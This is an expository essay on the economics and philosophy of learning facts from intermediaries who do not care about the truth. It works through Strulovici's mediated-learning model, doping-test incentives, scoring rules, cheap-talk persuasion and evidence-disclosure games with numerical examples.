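# Truthful reporting by agents who do not care about the truth

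## Learning a fact from people who do not care whether it is true

People know most facts about vaccines, crimes and past wars only because someone else investigated and reported them. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when the outcome for each depends on the others' choices, treats such reporting as a problem of incentives. Investigating takes effort, and a false report is often as easy to write as a true one. An investigator who cares about the truth may look carefully and report honestly anyway. The harder case is an investigator whose income, career and comfort depend on what everyone reports and not at all on what happened.

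In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), Bruno Strulovici, an economist at Northwestern University, asked whether a society could learn anything if it relied on investigators who do not care about the truth. Strulovici uses the term *mediated learning* for any situation in which citizens must rely on intermediaries because they cannot check the fact themselves. Well-designed payments can produce honest work if anyone can examine the evidence again without limit, as with a written mathematical proof, but no payments can if the supply of evidence is limited and every examination uses some of it up.

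### One athlete, two bottles

Strulovici's running example is a doping control. An athlete gives urine or blood, which goes into two sealed containers, A and B. A laboratory analyses the A sample and the B sample goes into storage, according to the World Anti-Doping Agency's leaflet for athletes, *The 11 Stages of Doping Control* (2015). Sport Integrity Australia tells the athletes it tests that they have the right to have the B sample analysed too after a positive result.

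Suppose two laboratories do this work. The first tests A and publishes one word, "doped" or "clean". The second reads that report, tests B and publishes its own word. The public sees only these two words.

Strulovici notes that in real doping control one laboratory often handles both the A and B samples. He thinks this can make the incentive problem more direct, and mentions nationally organised doping schemes. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same laboratory to test both samples unless WADA approves an exception. The standard includes safeguards. The athlete, a representative or an independent witness checks the seal on the B bottle and watches the laboratory open it, and a negative B result cancels the positive finding. The athlete can also obtain the data afterwards. But the laboratory alone is responsible for interpreting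 those data, and a spectator at home still has to rely on its report.

Now suppose that neither laboratory cares whether the athlete doped. One would enjoy the publicity of catching a cheat, the other wants to stay on good terms with the sport's governing body, and both would rather not pay for the test. Can the federation that hires them design a payment schedule that gets both laboratories to test their bottles and report what they find?

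### The vocabulary of the problem

An *agent* is anyone who reports on the fact. An *investigator* must pay to learn something, as both laboratories must, while a *witness* learns it for free, like a teammate who walks in on an injection. An agent's *payoff* is a number equal to everything the agent gains minus everything it loses. For example, a laboratory that collects a fee of 300 and spends 100 on the test has a payoff of 200. The 100 is the *cost of investigation*. Strulovici allows any cost above zero, however small. Even a tiny cost matters, because a laboratory that expects the same income whatever it reports will skip the test to save the money.

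A *signal* is evidence correlated with the fact. A positive result from a test that is right nine times in ten is an imperfect signal of doping. The *prior* is the probability someone assigns to the fact before a signal arrives, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Take two fans, one who thinks it 20% likely that the athlete doped and one who thinks it 80% likely. If both know that the laboratory tested honestly, a positive report moves the first fan to about 69% and the second to about 97%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 28. If both think that the laboratory wrote its report without looking, their probabilities do not change. Strulovici concludes from such cases that citizens who distrust every intermediary can rationally go on disagreeing about, say, a corruption charge after all the official reports are out.

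An agent *works* if it pays the cost of looking for a signal, *shirks* if it does not look, and *fabricates* if it reports a signal it did not find. A laboratory that announces a positive result without opening its bottle has both shirked and fabricated.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no agent gains by changing only his own strategy. Suppose the federation pays each laboratory a bonus when the two reports agree. If both always write "clean" without testing, neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the reports are useless. Strulovici uses a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent must also make the best choice for himself at every later point in the game, given what he then believes. Each agent must also form those beliefs from earlier reports using the rules of probability wherever they apply.

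A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice when the others are truthful. A bonus for every report of "doped" is not incentive compatible, since a laboratory whose test came back negative earns more by lying. An *informative equilibrium* is one in which at least one agent's report has some chance of resting on real evidence. Two laboratories that between them opened one bottle in a thousand would meet this condition. The negative result is stronger because the condition is so easy to meet. If no informative equilibrium exists, the public learns nothing, not even slowly or with errors.

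### If the truth comes out later

The federation's problem is easy if everyone eventually finds out whether the athlete doped. It can wait until then and pay a laboratory an amount R if its report was correct and nothing otherwise.

Suppose an athlete is equally likely to be doped or clean, and the test is right 90% of the time in either case. A laboratory that guesses without testing is right half the time and expects to earn 0.5R. A laboratory that tests and reports the result is right 90% of the time and expects to earn 0.9R minus the cost of the test, c. Testing therefore pays at least as well as guessing if 0.4R is at least c. If the test costs 100, the federation must offer at least 250. If it offers 300, a laboratory expects to earn 150 by guessing and 170 by testing and reporting the result, but to lose 70 by testing and reporting the opposite.

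The same device can overcome a bias. Suppose that the first laboratory gains publicity worth 100 whenever it reports "doped", whether or not the report is true. It could now skip the test and accuse every athlete, which brings 0.5R + 100. Honest testing brings 0.9R plus an average of 50 from publicity, since half the results are positive, and the test costs 100, which leaves 0.9R − 50. Honest testing is therefore more profitable once R exceeds 375. The laboratory still has no interest in justice, but the federation has made accuracy worth more to it than publicity.

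An uneven prior causes more trouble. If only one athlete in ten dopes, a laboratory can write "clean" every time and be right in 90% of cases, as often as if it had tested. A flat reward for correct reports then gives it no reason to test, however large the reward. Paying more for correct reports of the less likely result restores the incentive. Suppose a correct "clean" earns R and a correct "doped" earns 9R. A laboratory that never tests expects 0.9R whichever word it writes. One that tests and reports honestly expects 1.62R before costs, so it gains by testing if the test costs less than 0.72R.

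*Proper scoring rules* are the general form of such payments. The agent states a probability instead of a single word. His payment depends on that probability and on what turns out to be true, and he expects the most by stating exactly what he believes. The best-known example is based on the quadratic penalty that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. In the doping case, a laboratory that states a probability q of doping would receive R(1 − (1 − q)²) if the athlete doped and R(1 − q²) if not. If the laboratory's real belief is p, its expected payment is highest at q = p, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

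The rule also rewards effort, because any signal that shifts the laboratory's belief raises its expected payment. The size of the increase depends on the prior. With an even prior, the 90% test is worth 0.16R under the quadratic rule. With a prior of one in ten, it is worth only about 0.035R, so the federation would have to set R near 2,850 to cover a test that costs 100. That is expensive, but a federation with a large enough budget can afford it.

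### If it never does

All of these payments depend on everyone being able to see the fact later. This is possible with weather forecasts, since everyone can see whether it rained, but mostly not with doping. An athlete may confess years afterwards, or the police may find a dealer's ledger, but the confession is another report by someone with something to gain or lose, and the ledger reaches the public through the officers who say they found it. In *Mediated learning*, the abstract of a talk on an earlier version of the work, Strulovici makes this objection to economic models in which evidence simply arrives from outside. Even an accidental discovery needs somebody to report it, and that person's motives can also be questioned.

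In Strulovici's notation, the payoff of agent *i* is V(m, ω) − c if the agent works and V(m, ω) if not, where m is the whole sequence of reports, past and future, and ω is the fact. V includes fees, fines and career prospects, along with any pleasure the agent takes in seeing the athlete banned. Strulovici calls an agent *non-ethical* if V depends on m alone, a technical term that does not mean the agent is wicked. A payment for accuracy would make V depend on ω again, but the federation never observes ω, so it can base payments only on the reports.

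Another person's honest report can be a good substitute for the truth. Suppose that the federation pays the first laboratory R if the second one agrees with it, and that the second laboratory tests its bottle and reports the result faithfully. With an even prior and independent errors in the two tests, two honest reports agree 82% of the time, 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. A guess agrees half the time, so testing is now worth 0.32R to the first laboratory. R must therefore be at least 312.50, a quarter more than the 250 that was enough before, but the federation no longer needs the truth to be revealed.

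But the second laboratory also needs a reason to open its bottle. Nobody will test anything after it, and Strulovici shows that its report therefore no longer depends on the truth, so the first laboratory loses its incentive too.

### Grice's speaker and the economist's

Philosophers who write about learning from others have usually started with speakers who care about the truth. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice analysed talk as a cooperative activity in which each party contributes what their shared purpose requires. Two of his maxims are "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". These match the two ways a laboratory can fail, since one that reports the opposite of its test result breaks the first and one that guesses breaks the second. Grice thought it reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation,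 such as giving and receiving information, to follow the maxims. The non-ethical agent does not care about these goals, so the argument does not apply to him.

A second body of work, the epistemology of testimony, concerns when it is reasonable for a hearer to believe what he is told. David Hume held in 1748 that our trust in witnesses rests on our experience that reports usually agree with the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a child who waited for proof of reliability would never learn anything. In the continuing dispute, Elizabeth Fricker has argued that a hearer must watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, while Tyler Burge has argued that a hearer may accept what he is told unless he has a reason not to.

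According to Strulovici, one branch of this philosophy resolves the problem of lying by assuming norms of truthfulness and principles such as Grice's. Computer scientists make a similar assumption in the *Byzantine generals* problem, where generals must agree on a plan by exchanging messages and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals are assumed to follow the agreed procedure without being paid to. Strulovici's summary is fair to Grice and Reid but fits Hume less well, because Hume's hearer doesn't assume that anyone is honest and wants a track record. To establish a track record, someone must at some point have compared the reports with the facts. Without that comparison, the hearer can check reports only against other reports, as is the case for the federation with its two laboratories. C. A. J. Coady raised this difficulty against Hume on philosophical grounds.

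The economist's approach is also limited, because studying what payments could achieve among people with no regard for truth reveals little about how many such people there are. The approach is useful for identifying when a society needs honest people and when it can do without them.

### Four conditions for learning nothing

Strulovici presented early versions of this work in 2015, and Northwestern's Center for the Study of Industrial Organization issued it as a working paper in 2020. Strulovici's curriculum vitae, which includes talks scheduled for 2026, still lists it as a working paper. A related article on corruption among investigators who check one another came out in 2021.

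The paper's negative result holds when four things are true together:

1. The agents do not care about the truth. Neither laboratory's payoff changes with whether the athlete really doped.
2. The evidence suffers *information attrition*, meaning that the stock shrinks as agents use it, as it decays or as someone destroys it. Two bottles allow two tests.
3. No public revelation of the truth ever comes from outside.
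4. The agents proceed one after another, and each sees the earlier reports.

Under these conditions, every equilibrium is uninformative whatever the payments, as long as rewards and punishments are bounded and investigating has some cost. This holds even though Strulovici assumes that agents always receive the payments they are promised. Strulovici offers the result as a reference point, and it does not imply that investigation fails in practice. When people do learn from intermediaries, at least one of the four conditions must be false. Dropping a condition does not by itself guarantee that they learn, however, and the following sections examine in turn how much each condition matters, starting with the agents' indifference to the truth.

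## What a truth-independent preference is, and what one such speaker can convey

Strulovici calls an agent non-ethical, meaning indifferent to the truth, if his payoff V(m, ω), before any cost of investigating, varies with the list of reports m but not with the fact ω. The term describes the agent's payoff rather than his character. A person fits the definition if changing the fact, with all the reports held fixed, would leave his payoff the same. For example, if both laboratories report "doped", the first collects the same fee and publicity whether the athlete cheated or a technician mixed up the labels.

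The definition allows many kinds of V. V may fall when a later investigator contradicts the agent and rise when the public believes him. It may add up rewards over many years, or depend on what other people do because of the reports, such as a court's verdict.

A non-ethical agent can therefore have strong reasons to be accurate. Suppose that being contradicted would ruin him and that later investigators are likely to find the truth. The truth then matters to him only because it affects what others will report.

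### Hard cases

A prosecutor who wants only convictions is non-ethical. His payoff is R if the court finds the defendant guilty and zero if not, and the court decides based on the statements it hears. Strulovici distinguishes this technical term from the everyday one with the example of a prosecutor who wants the innocent convicted and the guilty acquitted. Nobody would call this man ethical, but he falls outside the definition of non-ethical because his payoff depends on whether the defendant is actually guilty. Unlike the first prosecutor, he has a reason to investigate, since he must find out who is innocent before he can have them convicted.

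A journalist after a scoop wants to publish something that earlier reports did not contain. Whether he succeeds depends only on the list of reports, so he is non-ethical. He is still non-ethical if his editor fires reporters whose stories other newspapers later contradict, because the editor also compares reports only with other reports.

A geologist who has put his savings into a mine, by contrast, has a stake in the truth. With every report held fixed, he is richer if the ore is there. But if he can sell his shares before anyone digs, his profit depends on the share price, which depends on the reports, so he is non-ethical again. Even if he cannot sell, his stake gives him only a reason to find out whether there is ore. He may still want other people to believe there is ore when there is none, for instance because he needs their money to dig. Strulovici suggests that a financial stake in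 the truth can help, but the stake has to reward reporting the truth as well as learning it.

Whether an expert who cares only about seeming able is non-ethical depends on what his judges can see. He is non-ethical if they can compare his report only with other reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an expert whose judges eventually observe the fact as well. His reputation then depends on the fact, even though he doesn't care about it for its own sake. Such an expert is honest only within limits, even though honest reports are right more often.

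Suppose that half of all analysts read a doping test correctly 80% of the time, the other half always read it correctly, and no analyst knows which kind he is. An analyst's reading is right 90% of the time on average. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, he reports it honestly only if people thought beforehand that the chance of doping was between 10% and 90%. If they thought it was 95%, a negative reading still leaves the chance at about 68%. He is then more likely to look competent if he writes "doped", so he writes that despite his negative reading.

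Ottaviani and Sørensen show that full honesty is impossible when signals vary continuously, except in specially balanced cases. In an earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (2002), they analysed an expert whose evidence could be of any strength and found that he sends at most two messages in equilibrium, so he can convey which way his evidence points but not how strongly.

In experiments, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023, *Looking into crystal balls*) found widespread misreporting even where honesty could have been an equilibrium under this theory. As the theory predicts, subjects were more truthful when the fact was more uncertain.

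In the last case, Strulovici considers a town where a citizen is more likely to offend if investigators have previously got his case wrong, either by accusing him falsely or by clearing him of something he did. An investigator who dislikes crime would then have a reason to get cases right, if he is patient enough to care about future crimes.

Strulovici's objection concerns the citizen. Suppose two men have the same conviction for burglary, but only one is guilty. Employers, police and courts see the same record, so both men face the same gains and losses from a future burglary. If one would do better by burgling, so would the other. Their past guilt or innocence can therefore affect what they do next only if both are indifferent between burgling and not burgling. Economists call this a *knife-edge* condition because any small private difference, such as one man needing money this week, upsets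 it.

The objection is convincing for citizens who differ only in their pasts. It is weaker if burglars differ from other people in lasting ways, since a habitual burglar cleared by an investigator will probably burgle again even if his motives are not finely balanced. It also fails if an innocent man wronged by the investigators becomes more willing to break the law out of resentment. But then the incentive depends on that man, who does care about the truth.

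### Wanting the truth to win

*On fraud*, by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright (2016), gives a reason to doubt what these cases suggest, that people would report truthfully if they cared about the truth in the right way. Bright was responding to reformers who blame scientific fraud on the pursuit of credit and want scientists to care more about accuracy.

In Bright's model, each scholar privately receives a signal favouring one answer to a shared question. Each then publishes an answer, which may differ from the one her signal favoured, and the community settles on an answer by something like a vote. A *credit seeker* wants the community to adopt the answer she published. A *truth seeker* wants it to adopt the true answer, whoever published it. A mixed type is satisfied only if the community adopts the true answer and she published that answer. Bright counts publishing an answer that one's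 signal did not favour as fraud, and it is fabrication in the sense used here.

Suppose three scholars ask whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and the majority answer prevails. The third scholar's data point to "yes", but she believes for other reasons that the data are misleading and the answer is "no". She expects the other two to split, so her paper will decide the matter. A truth seeker in her position publishes "no". A credit seeker gets credit for either answer, because the community will adopt whichever one she publishes. If fraud carries even a small risk of punishment, she does best by reporting her actual data.

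Bright proves that converting a credit seeker into a mixed type can remove a temptation to commit fraud only when she does not expect to sway the community, which is where her fraud would do the least harm. The conversion can also create new temptations. Bright also shows that pure truth seekers face fewer temptations than mixed types but still face some. A truth seeker has no reason to lie if she is almost certain that her own data are right, but Bright does not recommend such confidence, because it would mean trusting her own experiment even against everybody else's.

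The historical example is the makers of scientific atlases in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They drew an idealised specimen instead of the one in front of them because they feared readers would mistake the quirks of a single plant or crystal for features of the whole kind.

Bright acknowledges that it is hard to tell how often scientists now tell such "noble lies", and the theorems do not show that they are common. The model also only lets the truth seeker announce an answer. A real scientist who distrusts her data can publish them with her reasons for doubting them, which serves the truth better than inventing a result.

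Even so, the example shows that caring about the truth and reporting truthfully are different things. The credit seeker is non-ethical in Strulovici's sense, because her payoff depends only on what people publish and accept, yet she is the one who reports what she found.

### One speaker with nothing to show

The credit seeker's honesty depended on what other scholars published. Now suppose there is only one speaker. He learns the fact without effort or expense, has no evidence to show, and sends a message to a listener, who then acts. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because sending a message does not itself hurt the speaker and nobody can verify what it says. The speaker cares about what the listener does and not about the fact.

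Such a speaker must get the same expected payoff from every message he actually sends. If message x led the listener to act in a way the speaker liked better than the response to message y, he would prefer x whatever he had learned, because his preference does not depend on the fact. He would then never send y. So he can convey information only if he is indifferent between the messages he sends.

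A speaker with such a preference often cannot convey anything. For example, a laboratory might always want the public to think doping is as likely as possible. If the public put the probability of doping at 80% after reading "doped" and at 20% after reading "clean", the laboratory would write "doped" every time. It would be indifferent between the two words only if both led the public to the same probability, and then they would carry no information.

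A speaker who addresses several issues at once can credibly convey more. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) discusses a seller who wants to make a sale but does not mind which of several products the buyer takes. This seller can credibly say which product is best. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that a speaker can make some credible comparison even when far from neutral between the issues.

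The paper's example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal has a seriousness between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the audience starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both. The network gains from making either scandal look worse, but it gains more from the first, perhaps for partisan reasons. Its payoff is four times the audience's estimate of the first scandal's seriousness plus its estimate of the second's.

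Suppose the network simply announced which scandal was worse. Saying "the first" would move the estimates to 2/3 and 1/3, for a payoff of 3, and saying "the second" would move them to 1/3 and 2/3, for a payoff of 2. So the network would always name the first, and the audience would learn to ignore the announcement.

The network needs a different dividing line between the two messages. Each combination of the two scandals can be drawn as a point in a square, with a straight line through the centre. The network sends one message for points on one side of the line and the other message for points on the other side. Turning the line half a circle swaps the messages, which reverses the network's preference between them. The preference changes smoothly as the line turns, so at some angle the network must be indifferent.

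With these numbers, the network should play up the second scandal whenever its seriousness exceeds about 0.36 times that of the first, with both measured from the midpoint of 0.5. Playing up the second scandal moves the audience's estimates to about 0.44 for the first and 0.74 for the second. Playing up the first moves them to 0.56 and 0.26. The payoff is 2.5 either way, because the audience discounts the message that the network would otherwise overuse.

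Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a line exists for any continuous payoff and two or more issues, as long as the listener rules out no combination in advance. When the payoff is a weighted sum, as here, increasingly fine comparisons can reveal nearly everything except the dimension along which the speaker wants to exaggerate. But the network gains nothing by talking, because silence would also have brought it 2.5. Talking benefits speakers who prefer one high estimate and one low estimate to two middling ones. A seller is often in this position, since the buyer needs to like only one product.

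### What the speaker can gain

Lipnowski and Ravid worked out how much a speaker of this kind can gain in general. Their main example is a think tank advising a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One of the reforms is good and the other bad, with equal odds, and only the think tank knows which. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, put these numbers on the lawmaker's side of the example:

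| The lawmaker's choice | Lawmaker's payoff if reform 1 is good | Lawmaker's payoff if reform 2 is good | Think tank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reform 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reform 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the chance that it is good is at least 75%, since the status quo is worth 3 and 4 × 0.75 = 3. Without advice that chance is 50%, so nothing passes and the think tank gets 0. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because a lawmaker who trusted the think tank would pass whichever reform it named, and the think tank would always name reform 2.

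The think tank can make itself credible by making its favourite message less informative. When reform 2 is good, it always recommends reform 2. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two-thirds of the time and reform 2 the other third. A lawmaker who hears "reform 1" knows that reform 1 is good and passes it, which gives the think tank 1. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" thinks it 75% likely that reform 2 is good, because the think tank sends that message three times as often when reform 2 is good as when reform 1 is. Passing reform 2 and keeping the status quo are then equally attractive, so the lawmaker is willing to decide by tossing a coin. The toss is equally likely to give the think tank 2 or 0, which averages 1. Since both messages give it 1 on average, the think tank has no reason to depart from its plan.

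This exchange raises the think tank's expected payoff from 0 to 1 and the lawmaker's from 3 to about 3.33. With full information, the lawmaker would get 4.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a speaker can reach a given payoff higher than silence would bring exactly when some way of informing the listener would always give the speaker at least that payoff. Here, telling the lawmaker the truth would bring the think tank 1 in one case and 2 in the other, so it can reach 1. No way of informing the lawmaker guarantees it more.

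The think tank could do better if it could bind itself in advance to a rule for sending messages, even the rule it already follows. The same recommendations would bring it 5/3 if the lawmaker always passed reform 2 on hearing "reform 2", and the lawmaker would lose nothing by doing so. Without a binding promise, the think tank would then always say "reform 2", which would be worth 2 to it, while "reform 1" would be worth only 1. The coin toss keeps the think tank honest by giving up some of the possible gain. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that, under its assumptions, whenever cheap talk by such a speaker changes what the listener does, some other outcome would leave one of them better off and the other no worse off.

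### How fragile the indifference is

All of this assumes that the listener knows the speaker's tastes exactly. According to Steg and colleagues, Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria survives if the listener is slightly unsure of those tastes. Suppose the audience knows only that the network cares between 3.9 and 4.1 times as much about the first scandal as about the second. For any pair of messages, only one figure in that range makes the network indifferent between them. If its figure is slightly higher, it plays up the first scandal whatever the facts are, and if slightly lower, it always plays up the second. The audience can then learn only about the network's tastes from its choice of message, not about the scandals.

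Chakraborty and Harbaugh had anticipated part of this problem. They showed that communication is still possible if the speaker has fewer possible tastes than there are issues, or if one exact taste is likely enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether a listener can reasonably give any exact taste a positive probability. This seems reasonable for a seller on a published flat commission, but not for a newspaper's partisanship.

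Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, extends the objection to settings like the think tank's and gives a more basic reason for it. A speaker who does not care about the fact never strictly prefers to let his message depend on it. The think tank recommends reform 2 in two-thirds of cases. If it instead rolled a die and recommended reform 2 on any number from one to four, it would expect the same payoff, however the lawmaker responds to its recommendations.

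One reply is to let the speaker care very slightly about the fact. Steg and colleagues show that, with two possible states of the world, the speaker's best available payoff survives some such small changes, as long as the listener knows about them. Suppose the think tank values reform 2 at 2.1 when it is good and still at 2 when it is bad. Because of the lawmaker's coin toss, saying "reform 2" is now worth 1.05 to the think tank when reform 2 is good, and saying "reform 1" is worth 1, so the think tank strictly prefers to recommend reform 2. When reform 1 is good, it remains indifferent, as the plan requires. But a small change in the opposite direction breaks the plan. If the think tank values a good reform 2 at only 1.9, it prefers to recommend reform 1 exactly when reform 2 is good. According to Steg and colleagues, the only payoffs that survive every small change are those the speaker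 could have had without communicating.

The slight concern need not be ethical, and ethical concerns can even make communication worse. Barton examines speakers who put their own interest first and use ethics only to break ties. With two states, sympathy for the listener and a dislike of lying each stabilise some kinds of informative equilibrium. With more states, sympathy can end communication. In Barton's example, a salesperson has products that differ in quality, and the sales talk is credible only if the buyer sometimes makes a costly mistake. A sympathetic salesperson will not lead the buyer into such a mistake, so no credible message remains and the buyer learns nothing.

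The listener may also have a little private information. According to Steg and colleagues, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky found in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) that the speaker's best informative equilibrium survives this change exactly when some message removes all of the listener's uncertainty. The think tank's plan meets this condition, because it recommends reform 1 only when reform 1 is good.

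These replies show that a good deal of communication is still possible, but only when the speaker cares slightly about the fact in a way that favours telling the truth. For a speaker with no such concern, the best defence is that he gains very little by lying. If the network's weight is 4.01 instead of 4, it loses almost nothing by following the plan, and may do so out of habit.

### When the speaker must pay to learn

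Habit is a poor reason to expect the think tank to follow the plan described above if investigating which reform is good lowers its payoff. Suppose that investigating lowers it by 0.1, and that the lawmaker cannot see whether the think tank has investigated. If the lawmaker expects the plan to be followed, a think tank that investigates and follows it gets 0.9, while one that doesn't investigate gets 1, whether it always recommends reform 1 or rolls the die. The think tank therefore does not investigate. The lawmaker foresees this, ignores the recommendation and keeps the status quo, so the think tank gets 0.

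The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. If a speaker does not care about the fact, his best message is equally good whatever the fact is. Looking costs him c and cannot get him a better response, so he does better to send the message without looking. Paying him for particular messages can change which one is best, but the payment does not depend on the fact either, so he still has no reason to look. The second laboratory is in this position because it has the last bottle and nobody reports after it. The argument does not apply to a witness, who learns the fact at no cost, though he too may have small private reasons to prefer one report to another.

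The argument requires the work to be hidden. If the lawmaker could watch the think tank buy a study that was certain to reveal the answer, the think tank would have a reason to buy it, because a payoff of 0.9 is better than being ignored. In Strulovici's model, nobody sees whether an agent works. Similarly, an invoice for a doping test shows that the laboratory charged for the test, but the public has to trust that the laboratory ran it.

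## Which evidence can be faked, used up or repeated

The speakers in the previous section had only words to offer, and each could say anything regardless of the truth. An agent may also have evidence to show, such as a document, a printout or a sealed bottle. How much this evidence helps depends on whether anyone can fake it and whether it lasts.

Whether evidence can be faked is independent of whether it can be used up. A physicist can measure the mass of the electron as often as she likes, but she can also write down a number without measuring anything. A seller may own the only copy of a certificate that nobody can fake, and he can still burn it. Economists call evidence that people can hide but not fake *hard evidence*. The term used here is *unforgeable evidence*.

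### A certificate the seller can hide but not fake

Suppose a dealer wants to sell a used car for as much as possible. An inspector has graded the car poor, fair or good and given the dealer a certificate that nobody can alter. Buyers will pay 1,000 for a poor car, 2,000 for a fair one and 6,000 for a good one. They consider the three grades equally likely, and they know the dealer has a certificate. He can show it or withhold it.

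If dealers never showed their certificates, buyers would pay the average value, 3,000. A dealer with a good car can get 6,000 by showing his certificate, so he shows it. Buyers then know that a silent dealer has a poor or fair car, and they offer him 1,500. A dealer with a fair car can get 2,000 by showing his certificate, so he shows it too. Only dealers with poor cars are still silent. Buyers work this out and offer 1,000, so these dealers gain nothing by hiding the grade.

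The general argument goes back to two papers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and may make any true statement about the number. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport any.

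The dealer's preferences are truth-independent, since he wants the highest price whatever the car is like. But the car's quality affects what he can show. A dealer with a poor car cannot produce a "good" certificate, whereas the think tank in the previous section could recommend reform 2 whichever reform was good. In Strulovici's model, every agent can send any message, regardless of what he has found, so the disclosure argument does not apply.

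Evidence that nobody can fake can also give an agent a reason to investigate. The laboratory with the last bottle had no reason to test it when it could just write "doped" or "clean". Suppose a positive test produces a printout that nobody can fake, and the federation pays 300 for a positive printout and nothing otherwise. With an even prior, half of all tests come out positive, so testing earns the laboratory 150 on average and costs 100. The laboratory tests the bottle and shows any positive result, so the federation can treat silence as a negative result. If only one athlete in ten dopes, 18% of tests come out positive, and the payment must exceed about 556 to make testing worthwhile. In both cases the scheme works with a single bottle, and nobody needs to check the laboratory's work afterwards.

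All this depends on what prevents forgery. Grossman's buyer can count the apples at home and return the box under a guarantee, so the seller cannot profit from lying. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws, but to enforce such laws, somebody has to find out who lied. The dealer's certificate is reliable only if the inspector looked at the car, and the printout only if the laboratory tested the right athlete's urine. When nobody can observe the fact later, unforgeable evidence often depends on the honesty of whoever produced it.

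### Dealers who may have no certificate

Full revelation also requires buyers to know that the dealer has a certificate. Milgrom notes that his result assumes buyers can detect when a salesman is withholding something. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

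Suppose that half of all dealers have no certificate, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their cars, and cannot prove that they have none. If only dealers with good certificates show them, the dealers who show nothing are those without certificates, whose cars are worth 3,000 on average, and those hiding poor or fair grades. The cars of these two groups together are worth 2,400 on average. A dealer with a fair certificate therefore prefers to hide it, since showing it would bring only 2,000, and a dealer with a poor certificate gains even more by hiding. The dealers who really have no certificate lose, because buyers suspect them of hiding one.

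Dealers disclose more when more of them have certificates. Once more than 75% have one, those with fair cars do better by showing theirs. At 90%, a silent dealer gets 1,500, which is still more than the 1,000 a poor car is worth. Dealers with poor cars therefore hide their certificates as long as some dealers have none, although the gain from hiding shrinks towards zero as the share with certificates approaches 100%.

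Milgrom considered a different limit, where the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Evidence that passes through many people can be more heavily selected. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, studied successive agents who each inherit a file of signals, may add one of their own, and choose what to pass on. In their example, a firm's managers want new recruits to believe that hard work is rewarded. Managers can remove cases from the training material but cannot invent them. The recruits cannot see what earlier managers removed, or whether the material was lost at some point and started again.

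In Dye's setting, a speaker who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. Antić and Pei found the opposite for a succession of managers. A file with many success stories suggests that many managers have contributed to it without a break, and so have probably removed many failures. Another mildly encouraging story can therefore make a recruit more pessimistic. When the file reaches the next manager reliably enough, managers pass on only the most favourable kind of case. This holds for equilibria in which anyone who discloses a signal also discloses every better one he has. Recruits learn something from the file, but not everything, even though every story in it is true.

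### Paying witnesses who may lack proof

Banerjee and Chen (2025) asked when rewards and fines can solve the problem of missing evidence in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*. Their agents have truth-independent preferences. In the main result, the agents are witnesses who all know the fact, but each may lack proof of it.

In their example, a government wants to give the drilling rights for an oil field to one firm if the deposit is small, to a second if it is medium, and to a third if it is large. Each firm wants the rights whatever the size. All three firms know the size, but the government does not. If the deposit is large, each firm has a 60% chance of holding a test result that rules out a small deposit. If it is medium, the chance is 40%, and if it is small, no such result exists.

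Suppose the deposit is medium and the firms claim it is small. Some firm may have a test result that disproves the claim, and the government can pay that firm to reveal it.

If the deposit is medium and the firms claim that it is large, no document disproves the claim. But the firms cannot produce the test result often enough, because each has it only 40% of the time, compared with 60% for a large deposit. Banerjee and Chen use bets to exploit this difference. In their analogy, one player knows that a black card is missing from a deck. Others have little reason to believe him if he just says so, but he can offer to pay a dollar if the next card is black and receive 99 cents if it is red. He would lose half a cent on average with a full deck but gains about one and a half cents with a black card missing, so offering the bet shows that he believes one is missing. In the oil case, one firm can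 bet a dollar at even odds that another will not produce the test result. This bet loses 20 cents on average if the deposit is large and the other firm shows everything it has, and wins at least 20 cents on average if the deposit is medium.

The government fails if the deposit is large and the firms claim that it is medium. Each firm can choose to show its test result only two-thirds of the time when it has one, so the result appears 40% of the time, exactly as often as it would with a medium deposit. Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. No bet can detect it, and no document rules out a medium deposit, so the government cannot reliably give the rights to different firms in these two cases. If firms had a document that exists only when the deposit is large, even one time in ten, the government could tell the two cases apart.

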